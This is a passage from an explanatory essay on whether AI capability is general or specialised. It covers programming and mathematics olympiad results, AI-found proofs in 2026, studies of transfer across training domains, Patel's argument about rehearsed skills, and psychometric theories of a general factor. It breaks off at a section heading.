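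OpenAI then tried o3, a later model with more reinforcement learning, on the same six problems. OpenAI gave o3 each problem whole, generated 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. People still chose this selection rule, but it was very simple. o3 scored 396 with the normal limit of 50 submissions.

OpenAI also estimated the models' ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, by simulating contests held there. These figures separate the effects of o1-ioi's extra training and its selection procedure:

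| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2,092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2,724 | 99.8th |

The simplest adaptation, rejecting programs that failed the examples in the problem statement, added 285 points, compared with 134 for the extra training and 122 for the rest of the procedure.

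o3 did some of this checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but easy to get right, and compared the two on small inputs. In one case it tested its solution on random strings of up to four letters, for which the slow program could try every possibility. According to OpenAI, this strategy emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone designing it. Competitive programmers have long used the same trick, however, so o3 may have first come across it in its training text and learned from the rewards when to use it.

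The comparison is flawed because o3 was a stronger model. It had more training than o1-ioi, and the version that took the olympiad problems had also learned from more recent data. Better selection doesn't explain o3's whole lead. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi earned only 362 points, so even a perfect choice among those programs would have left it behind o3. OpenAI would have needed to run o3 with and without the hand-designed procedure to measure how much it still helped, and it reported no such test.

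The results therefore show that a stronger model could do without rules that had helped a weaker one. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson, although o3's training may have been nearly as specialised as the weaker model's. OpenAI did not report how much of o3's reinforcement learning used programming problems.

### Better selection for an existing model

Eight months later, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA showed how much a selection procedure could add without any change to the model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Their procedure, GenCluster, generated 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 problems and grouped them by their outputs, much as OpenAI had done. It then ran a tournament in which each group played ten matches against randomly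 chosen opponents. In each match, the language model judged which of two programs, one representing each group, was better. GenCluster submitted programs from the groups with the most wins before the others.

The researchers compared this with other ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem from the same programs:

| Method of choosing | Score |
|---|---|
| Programs with the longest reasoning | 277 |
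| Largest groups first | 300 |
| Random choice | 300 |
| Groups that agreed most with the majority on each test | 314 |
| GenCluster's tournament | 447 |

The gold threshold that year was 438. Majority voting works well for many mathematics questions, but only a small fraction of the programs for a hard olympiad problem are correct, so the majority is often wrong.

Choosing the longest reasoning is close to the rule OpenAI used for o3, but here it did worse than choosing at random. Perhaps o3's longest attempts were good because they included its own checks. If so, a simple rule may depend on a model that does more of the work itself, such as checking. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different problems and different ways of generating programs.

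With gpt-oss-120b, selecting answers by tournament scored 147 points more than selecting them at random. The procedure was partly specific to contests, since it relied on subtasks, test inputs and a limit on submissions. But asking a model to judge pairs of answers requires no knowledge of algorithms, and people could use the same method to choose among essays.

### Training a model for contests

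In September 2026, a team that included many of the same researchers combined training with a new procedure for making attempts (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). They started from two NVIDIA models: Nano, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time, and Ultra, which has 550 billion and uses 55 billion at a time.

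First they trained both models to imitate worked solutions. They collected 22,000 contest problems and had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write about 1.2 million solutions for Nano and 478,000 for Ultra. They then trained Nano with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a program that earned full marks and 0 for any other. They lacked the resources to do this for Ultra.

The last stage, GenCorrect, changed how the models worked during a contest. In each of five rounds, a model wrote up to 200 programs for a problem, and GenCorrect submitted ten that differed as much as possible. The model then received the scores and some of its earlier programs, and tried again. If one program had solved the small subtasks and another a large one, the model could try to combine their ideas.

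Here are the scores on the 2025 olympiad after each stage:

| Stage | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After training on worked solutions, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 | not done |
| With five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |

Ficek and colleagues call the Ultra model that scored 304 "general" because they had not yet adapted it to a particular olympiad. But they had already trained it on hundreds of thousands of contest solutions, so its score before that training, 273, is the fairer starting point. Contest training raised Ultra's score by only 31 points but more than doubled Nano's, apparently because the larger model had already learned much of what the training covered.

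GenCorrect added far more to Ultra's score, but its feedback was less valuable than the table implies, because the earlier rows show scores from only one attempt. With 200 attempts and no limit on submissions, Ultra scored 505 and Nano 461 without feedback. GenCorrect reached about the same scores with 50 submissions per problem. Ultra scored less than Nano in the first round but overtook it later, which suggests that Ultra made better use of the feedback. Both models improved less on problems from a university contest where the only feedback was whether a program had passed every test.

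The specialised models still scored lower than the models used to train them. On a single attempt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 55.3% of the available points, while Ultra scored 50.7% after training. GLM-5.2, another language model that the team did not adapt, scored 66.0%. Contest training seems to have worked partly by giving NVIDIA's models skills that other models already had.

For the 2026 olympiad, the team built a version for that contest. It used GLM-5.2's solutions to train Ultra, which raised the single-attempt score on the 2025 problems to 59.4%. It then stored the parameters less precisely, which lowered the score by 6.6 percentage points but made the model 3.7 times as fast, allowing many more attempts. In the fifth round, the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200, ran them on test inputs it had generated, and submitted the ten that scored best.

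The system worked on the problems during the real contest, without internet access and with the same limits on time and submissions as the students. It scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best student. Ficek and colleagues believe it was the first AI system to beat the top human score on any IOI problem set. The comparison was not equal in computing power, because the system used up to 760 advanced graphics chips.

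After the contest, the team ran the standard five rounds five times on the same problems. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. The special final round may therefore have added about 14 points, but the whole difference could be due to chance. Refinement and training on many contests clearly raised NVIDIA's scores, but there is little evidence that tailoring the last round to one contest helped. Running the same five rounds with GLM-5.2 itself would better test whether the contest training was needed.

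### The mathematical olympiad

Mathematics went through a similar change between 2024 and 2025. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the problems and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal.

AlphaGeometry 2 worked only on geometry. A language model suggested additions to the diagram, such as a new point or line, and a separate program used fixed rules to work out what followed. AlphaProof adapted AlphaZero's method to Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A proof resembles a game in which each move is a logical step and the player wins by reaching the theorem. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. The systems took up to three days on a problem,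 while students have four and a half hours for three problems.

A year later, language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limits. Google still prepared its model for the task by training it on theorem-proving data and giving it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems.

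The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2025 successes at the mathematical olympiad, the IOI and a university programming contest came from an agent framework that paired an unreleased reasoning model with GPT-5. If so, OpenAI used largely the same system to write proofs and programs, whereas DeepMind had needed two systems for mathematics alone. OpenAI's models were also newer and more powerful, so these results, like o3's, don't show how much specialisation by itself helps or hurts.

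### Research mathematics in 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a good student can find in a few hours. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and the laboratories published some details of the methods.

The clearest example of a general-purpose model's success is OpenAI's May 2026 result on the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that carefully spaced grids were essentially the best arrangement. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more such pairs than the grids, by a factor that grows with the number of points.

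OpenAI states that the proof came from a "new general-purpose reasoning model" that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, aimed at this problem or given a special framework for searching through proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise describes it as a language model trained for general reasoning. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, and outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it. The proof is strong evidence for a shared model, although the model's skill in mathematics, like language models' skill at chess, may have come mainly from training data on the subject.

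With little mathematical guidance, Anthropic's Claude found a new lower bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. According to Anthropic, a staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The staff member told it to try again. Working in Claude Code, a tool made for programmers, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks.

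OpenAI's staff did more to direct the work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids such as air and water. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether speeds in a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force.

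The proof came from a group of about 10,000 agents running an internal model that was still in training. The agents could exchange messages, run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff asked some groups to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. A separate group of nearly 100 agents soon solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey thick. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.

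They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the public model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it.

The origin of the choice of approach is in some dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had already used AI to solve a related problem about fluids pushed by a force. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI turned to forced flows after learning about their work. OpenAI says that rumours of a breakthrough prompted its effort, but that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It also says it gave its agents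 every version of the problem. Even by OpenAI's account, people decided which problem was most promising and how the groups should share what they had learned.

Most results need far fewer than 10,000 agents. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published in October 2026, announced a broad range of results from the same internal model. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot that spends longer on each answer.

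### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether any combination of *n* yes/no values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the values. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* steps, or about 10^30 for 100 values. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

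Earlier algorithms were faster than trying every combination, but the exponent in their running time was always a fixed fraction of *n*. In the new algorithms, the exponent falls below any such fraction, even a millionth of *n*, once *n* is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also shows how to count the combinations that satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem.

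Anthropic attributes the core algorithm to an "internal Claude research model", which found it on October 16 with 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of output and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and a version of the proof in Lean confirms the result. Anthropic does not say whether the model had special training in mathematics or what tools it used, so the work is less useful for comparing general and specialised systems than for showing that the model needed no human help with the central idea.

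After the discovery, people still had to understand the results. On its page for the paper, Anthropic describes the text as mainly AI-generated and mentions human understanding of only "some parts". In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its own manuscripts on this and two other results "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

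The algorithms matter for theory rather than practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Szeider also confirms that the statement OpenAI checked in Lean correctly expresses the intended result.

General models may have done so well in both fields partly because computers can check the work. Developers can run a program on test cases or check a proof in Lean, then use the result as a reward in reinforcement learning. Agents can use the same checks to discard bad ideas as they work. Novels have no comparable test, so success at programming and mathematics is weaker evidence that the same methods would produce a good novel.

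## Training a language model in one domain and testing it in others

A language model that proves theorems and writes programs may use the same learned skills for both, or it may have learned each separately from the huge amount of mathematics and code in its training data. To find out, researchers can train a model further in one domain and measure how its performance changes in others.

### How the experiments work

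Researchers copy a model, train the copy on mathematics problems, for example, and give both versions the same tests of programming, law or conversation. The design resembles the studies of chess lessons, but the comparison is cleaner because the two versions were identical at the start. Apart from chance, any difference in their results comes from the training.

Even so, a model can score higher on a subject without getting better at it. A *base model* has only learned to continue text, so its response to a legal question may contain the right answer somewhere in a page of rambling. If it learns from mathematics training to end with one clear answer, its law score will rise even though its legal reasoning hasn't improved.

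The effect on other domains also depends on the training method. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions word by word, often ones that a stronger model wrote. Reinforcement learning instead makes the model's own successful attempts more probable. If a model usually solves an equation in three lines and the stronger model writes two pages, imitation changes every habit in which they differ, even habits unrelated to equations. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally, so it should disturb the model's other abilities less.

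### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that various developers had trained to reason. For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other domains. Gains carried over more often in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation, but the models also differed in many other ways.

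The researchers therefore trained one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, by both methods on the same mathematics problems. A larger Qwen model wrote the solutions to imitate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
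| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both versions improved greatly at mathematics, but the one trained by imitation got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues also looked at which words each version used more after training. In mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly affected words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation affected many words unrelated to the task.

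A 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* concludes that transfer depends on whether a model learns from its own attempts, and that the training signal can come from rewards or imitation. *ROSS* (2026) fits this explanation. A Qwen model trained to reproduce its own mathematics solutions improved on every programming and instruction-following test the researchers tried. The same method applied to programming gave mixed results in mathematics, where scores fell by 1.8 points on one competition and rose by 1.6 and 2.7 on two others.

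Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, divided reasoning into five skills: calculating, listing possibilities, simulating a process, recalling facts and checking for errors. Training on mathematics with reinforcement learning kept these skills fairly balanced, while training on it by imitation tended to improve one or two and push others below their starting level. Neither method helped much with tasks that required little reasoning.

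In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic about reinforcement learning. They compared 18 published models with the versions developers had trained them from. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the domains they had trained in and lost 3.2 points elsewhere, but results varied widely. One programming model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it, while a larger model from the same series gained about 25 points both inside and outside that domain.

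Hu and colleagues then trained copies of a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Training on mathematics improved the model's scores in mathematics and programming, but not in law, medicine or finance. Its average score outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points. When they repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, that average rose by 1.4 points.

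Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of reasoning each subject requires. Mathematics and programming both proceed in definite logical steps, whereas a legal question may require interpreting a long and ambiguous document. This accounts for the transfer from mathematics to programming. But the copy that trained on questions from other subjects got better at mathematics and worse at the tests of law, medicine and finance. They suggest that flexible reasoning includes the elements of structured reasoning, which could explain the gain in mathematics but not the losses in the other subjects. Perhaps the training questions had little in common with those tests.

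### Training agents in one environment

Other researchers have trained *agents*, models that pursue a goal over many steps. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five simulated environments: an online shop, questions to answer with a search engine, household chores, a crafting game and a grid world. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time. The smaller model gained an average of about 51 points in the environment where it trained and 3.3 points in the other four. The larger model gained about 41 points where it trained and 3.4 in the others.

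The individual results are more informative than these small averages. After training with the search engine, the larger model's score in the online shop rose from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained agent pasted a customer's whole request into the search box, while the trained one had learned to pick out the important details. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, searching well is an element the two tasks share.

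Training in the grid world had the opposite effect, reducing the shop score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world gives the agent a list of the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on this list, which it didn't have in the shop. The score fell because of this dependence, not because the model lacked the capacity for both skills.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six social environments. Training transferred most clearly between environments where the interaction had a similar structure. Training on a calendar task made a model much worse at haggling and job interviews.

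Tasks that look alike don't always help each other. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on household chores and another on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box around a grid. They then tested both on simulated laboratory work, which involves much the same actions as the chores. Both kinds of training lowered the model's success rate, but chores lowered it more. It fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after Sokoban and to 10.0% after chores. The model's score in an online shop also fell, from 38.3% to 34.0% after Sokoban and to 30.5% after chores.

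Liu and colleagues suspect that training on Sokoban did less damage because the game requires more planning and gives the agent more information to sort through. Four environments are too few to establish this, but they tested the effect of extra information directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the training environments. Models trained this way had 6% to 33% higher total success in the other environments than models given ordinary training from the same starting point, though most scores were still below those of the original model. In *Connect the Dots* (2026), however, a model trained on a grid game improved somewhat at a different game and at simulated terminal work.

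The clearest broad gains come from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team. They trained a model to predict how a computer would respond to an action, instead of choosing the action itself. One version received this reinforcement learning only on terminal commands, the typed instructions that programmers use to control a computer. Its predictions improved in three other domains as well:

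| Domain | Score before | Score after terminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal commands | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Requests to outside tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The Qwen team conclude that the model learned general facts about how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. But the gains appeared within ten training steps, and the model had no earlier training in this kind of prediction, so part of the improvement may come from learning what a good prediction should look like, such as how much detail to include.

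Another of their experiments is better evidence of a shared internal mechanism. After training on prediction in several domains, the model also became better at acting. Its success rate on terminal tasks rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, and its score for calling software functions correctly rose from 62.3 to 71.3, although its prediction training included no such calls.

The model's reasoning suggests that it improved because it learned to predict the effects of its actions more accurately. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before training, the model wrongly predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it ran out of time. After training, it predicted that the server would reject the messages before checking the route, so it added the list to the accepted recipients and solved the problem. Across a set of terminal tasks, the proportion of correct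 predictions in its reasoning rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

### Why the results disagree

The training method and the similarity of the tasks explain some of the differences, but the starting model matters too. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, applied the same reinforcement learning, with the same 48,000 mathematics problems, to Qwen3-14B-Base and to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Outside mathematics, the two models often moved in opposite directions:

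| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (one of four tests) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Science questions | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Programming contests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Using tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions in a conversation | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

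Cheng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics makes some strategies more common and suppresses others, and these preferences carry over to other tasks. In an idealised case where training removes every strategy it doesn't favour, and a suitable strategy always leads to the right answer,

success after training = share of favoured strategies that work ÷ share of all favoured strategies

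where both shares come from the model before training. In this invented example, two models receive the same training and face the same new task:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured strategies that work on the new task | 20% | 20% |
| Favoured strategies that fail on it | 20% | 20% |
| Other strategies that work | 0% | 60% |
| Other strategies that fail | 60% | 0% |
| **Success before training** | **20%** | **80%** |
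| **Success after training** | **50%** | **50%** |

Training removes strategies from both models and adds no new ones. The first model improves because it loses strategies that failed, while the second gets worse because it loses strategies that worked.

Some direct evidence supports this account. On 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, compared with 3.24 before training. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that the original model hadn't used in 16 attempts at the same question, although the original model might have used it in more attempts. If this account is right, good transfer shows that different tasks share strategies, but the model may have learned them in its original training.

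Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, whereas Qwen3-14B-Base was a base model. Qwen therefore had more to gain from learning to answer in a usable form, which probably explains much of its rise from 11.8 to 53.6 on questions in a conversation.

The way researchers run a test can matter just as much. Before reinforcement learning, the same Qwen model scored 10.7 on a planning benchmark in Huan and colleagues' study and 54.3 on the same benchmark in Cheng and colleagues' study. Afterward it scored about 65 or 66 in both, so the apparent gain was either 55 points or 12. The two studies also differ on whether mathematics training made Qwen slightly better or worse at following instructions. Small changes in a single experiment therefore mean little. Transfer from mathematics to programming is more consistent. It appears in both studies of Qwen and in Hu and colleagues' experiment,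 although Gemma hardly gained on the most similar programming test.

The effect of imitation also depends on the starting model. When Cheng and colleagues trained both models on solutions written by a larger Qwen model, Qwen's score on that programming test fell from 29.4 to 18.8, while Gemma's fell from 30.5 to 8.9, probably because Gemma's original responses differed more from the larger model's. Both models also fell from about 40% to zero on one science test. They had probably stopped giving answers in a form the test could grade, since a model that had only forgotten some science would still get a few questions right.

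*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (November 2026) tests whether language models can learn to revise a conclusion when its support is withdrawn. This skill is close to the belief revision that some people consider a universal principle of learning, so it should transfer if any skill does. Training on one of four kinds of problem improved performance on that kind, but transfer to the other three was uneven. Training on all four in turn helped with several of them, though the models sometimes forgot part of what they had learned earlier. A model can evidently learn to revise its conclusions in one kind of problem without learning a procedure that works reliably in all of them.

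### Patel's argument about rehearsed skills

AI companies don't rely on transfer alone. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for these companies' models. One environment might teach a model to navigate a web browser and another to build financial models in Excel. Patel points out that people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI that can do nearly all office work is not close.

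Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which change from day to day. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each task.

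Patel's choice between two futures is too stark, because learning on the job is a matter of degree. He himself expects gradual progress, with AI companies probably releasing some form of such learning in 2026 and a human-level version taking another five to ten years.

Patel considers two replies. The first is that teaching a model a skill once and giving every user a copy is more efficient than having each copy learn the skill on the job. Patel accepts this for using browsers and terminals, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. The second is that the companies only need to build an AI researcher, which can then invent a better way to learn. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century.

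That last objection looks weaker now that AI systems have solved long-open mathematical problems, whether or not they learn as children do. Their developers couldn't have trained them on the solutions, which nobody knew yet. But models get a lot of practice at mathematics, so these successes don't show that a model can quickly learn the habits of an unfamiliar office.

Another possible reply is that a learner becomes general by practising many different skills. TabPFN can handle an unfamiliar table because it trained on millions of different ones, and a model that has practised in thousands of environments might cope with a new one for the same reason. Xi and colleagues' results give this some support. After training in the online shop and then in a second environment, agents gained at least 10 points in the crafting game, which they had never played, compared with 7 points after training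 in the shop alone. But variety doesn't always help. When an agent trained in the crafting game then trained in the grid world, its shop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0.

People also train for longer than Patel's comparison suggests. An office worker who learns a new program in an afternoon has had ten or more years of schooling, which appears to improve a broad range of abilities. Surgeons and pilots rehearse particular procedures for years. These examples are good evidence against the claim that people need no special preparation, but they don't refute Patel's main point, because the office worker still learns the new program in an afternoon.

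Companies were still building training environments in 2026, but they had found cheaper ways to build them. The Qwen team used their prediction model to simulate about 4,000 environments for a type of office assistant that the model had not been trained on. An agent that practised in these simulations improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test of real tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another.

They also trained an agent to search the web in invented worlds, including one where 430 people had moved to Mars. Because the facts were fictional, the agent couldn't answer from memory and had to learn to search. Its score on real searches rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while a similar agent that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6. If a model can simulate the environments, preparing an agent for thousands of skills becomes much less expensive, although someone still has to decide what it should practise.

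Like the chess studies, most of these experiments don't measure how quickly the learner picks up something new. Xi and colleagues came closer to Patel's question by training an agent in the shop and then in the crafting game. It scored 82.5 in the game, compared with 80.9 for an agent trained only there, and its shop score barely changed. One model could therefore learn the second skill and keep the first, but the first barely raised its final score in the second. To test Patel's claim directly, researchers could give an experienced agent and an untrained copy the same unfamiliar software and compare how much practice each needs.

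## Correlated test scores in people and language models

Training experiments change one skill and measure the effect on others. Researchers can also give many people, or many AI models, a range of tests without training any skill. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a person's vocabulary helps predict their arithmetic. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by a single general intelligence, which he called *g*. AI models' scores show the same pattern, usually more strongly.

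### How to extract a general factor

Statisticians calculate a general factor from a table of correlations. Here is an invented one for four tests taken by a large group of people:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

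Suppose a single factor accounts for all of these correlations. Each test then has a *loading*, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. We can therefore work out the loading of vocabulary from its correlations with arithmetic and puzzles:

(vocabulary loading)² = (0.56 × 0.48) ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

The loadings of arithmetic and puzzles cancel out, which leaves 0.8 for vocabulary. Using memory instead of puzzles gives the same answer. The other loadings are 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory, and these four numbers reproduce the whole table.

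The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for. Here the average share is about 44%. Real tables never fit this neatly, so a computer finds the loadings that fit best. In real intelligence tests, *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021).

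Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. For the invented table it gives 57% instead of 44%, because it also counts some of the variation specific to each test. Some studies of AI models use one method and some use the other, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Explanations without a general ability

In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) ask whether *g* causes test scores to correlate, as temperature makes several thermometers agree, or only summarises the scores, as an economic index summarises the success of its companies without causing it. They complain that a century of research has produced no agreement about what *g* would be if it were a cause. Candidates have included the brain's processing speed, working memory and the functioning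 of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy.

Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that no general ability is needed to explain why test scores correlate. He suggested that the mind has very many small elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a sample of them. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, every bond in his model is equally likely to be sampled.

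Suppose there are 1,000 equally important bonds, and that being strong in one makes a person no more likely to be strong in another. Vocabulary uses 640 of them, arithmetic 490, puzzles 360 and memory 250, all chosen at random. Vocabulary and arithmetic will then have about 314 bonds in common, and their correlation will be

314 ÷ √(640 × 490) = 0.56

This is the correlation in the table, and the same calculation gives the other five. A statistician would extract the same general factor from these scores, even though nobody in this group has a general ability.

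Edward Thorndike, whose theory of transfer also relied on common elements, later gave a similar explanation. Critics object that some tests that seem to have a lot in common, such as repeating a list of digits forwards and backwards, often correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that such findings are robust. Conway and colleagues object instead that nobody has said what the bonds are. The original model also doesn't explain why tests form groups, such as verbal tests, that correlate especially well with one another.

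Van der Maas and colleagues favour an explanation called *mutualism*, in which abilities help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated reasoning, for example, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean. They borrow their equations from ecology, where similar ones describe species that benefit each other. Each ability has its own limit, which depends on genes and environment, and stops growing when

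*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is the final level of the ability, *K*ᵢ is its own limit, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* helps it.

In a hypothetical example, vocabulary and reasoning each raise the other with a strength of 0.25. One girl has a limit of 10 for both abilities and reaches 13.3 in each. A second girl has the same limit for reasoning but a limit of 14 for vocabulary. She reaches 17.6 in vocabulary and 14.4 in reasoning, so her higher vocabulary limit also makes her better at reasoning than the first girl. In a large population where the two limits are unrelated but vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 0.47.

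Such influences can be weak, and many pairs of abilities need not affect each other. This makes mutualism easier to reconcile with the training experiments, in which chess lessons and memory exercises had almost no effect on unrelated skills. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that *g* is already stable at age three, whereas mutualism should produce stronger correlations as children grow up. Van der Maas and a colleague replied that his main premise was wrong.

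Conway and Kristof Kovacs developed a third alternative, *process overlap theory*. According to this theory, a typical test question requires both specific processes, such as imagining a shape from another angle, and attention processes useful in many kinds of task, such as keeping a goal in mind. No single process is necessary for every question. A strong process can compensate for a weak one of the same kind, but good spatial skills can't make up for poor attention.

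In the mathematical version, the probability of a correct answer is the product of the probabilities of managing each part. Someone with a 90% chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of managing the attention part solves it 45% of the time. Perfect spatial skills would raise this to only 50%, but a 90% chance of managing the attention part would raise it to 81%. Poor attention therefore lowers a person's scores on the many tests that require it, which makes those scores correlate.

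This theory explains why tests form groups, and why *g* is so closely related to working memory. It also resembles Chiappe and MacDonald's account, in which people handle unfamiliar tasks largely by using the part of working memory that manages goals. But Conway and colleagues admit that they treated the attention processes as a black box. Their simulation also differs from a leading model of these processes, a discrepancy they attribute largely to problems with the methods of earlier studies.

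All of these explanations can account for a general factor, and simple versions of mutualism and Spearman's theory even predict identical correlations. A table of test scores therefore can't show that one mechanism operates in every task. But two of the alternatives also involve shared internal mechanisms. In Thomson's theory, tests have hundreds of bonds in common, and process overlap theory includes a few processes that many tests use. Only mutualism can explain correlated scores when the abilities have nothing in common by the time a person takes the tests.

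### What differences between people leave out

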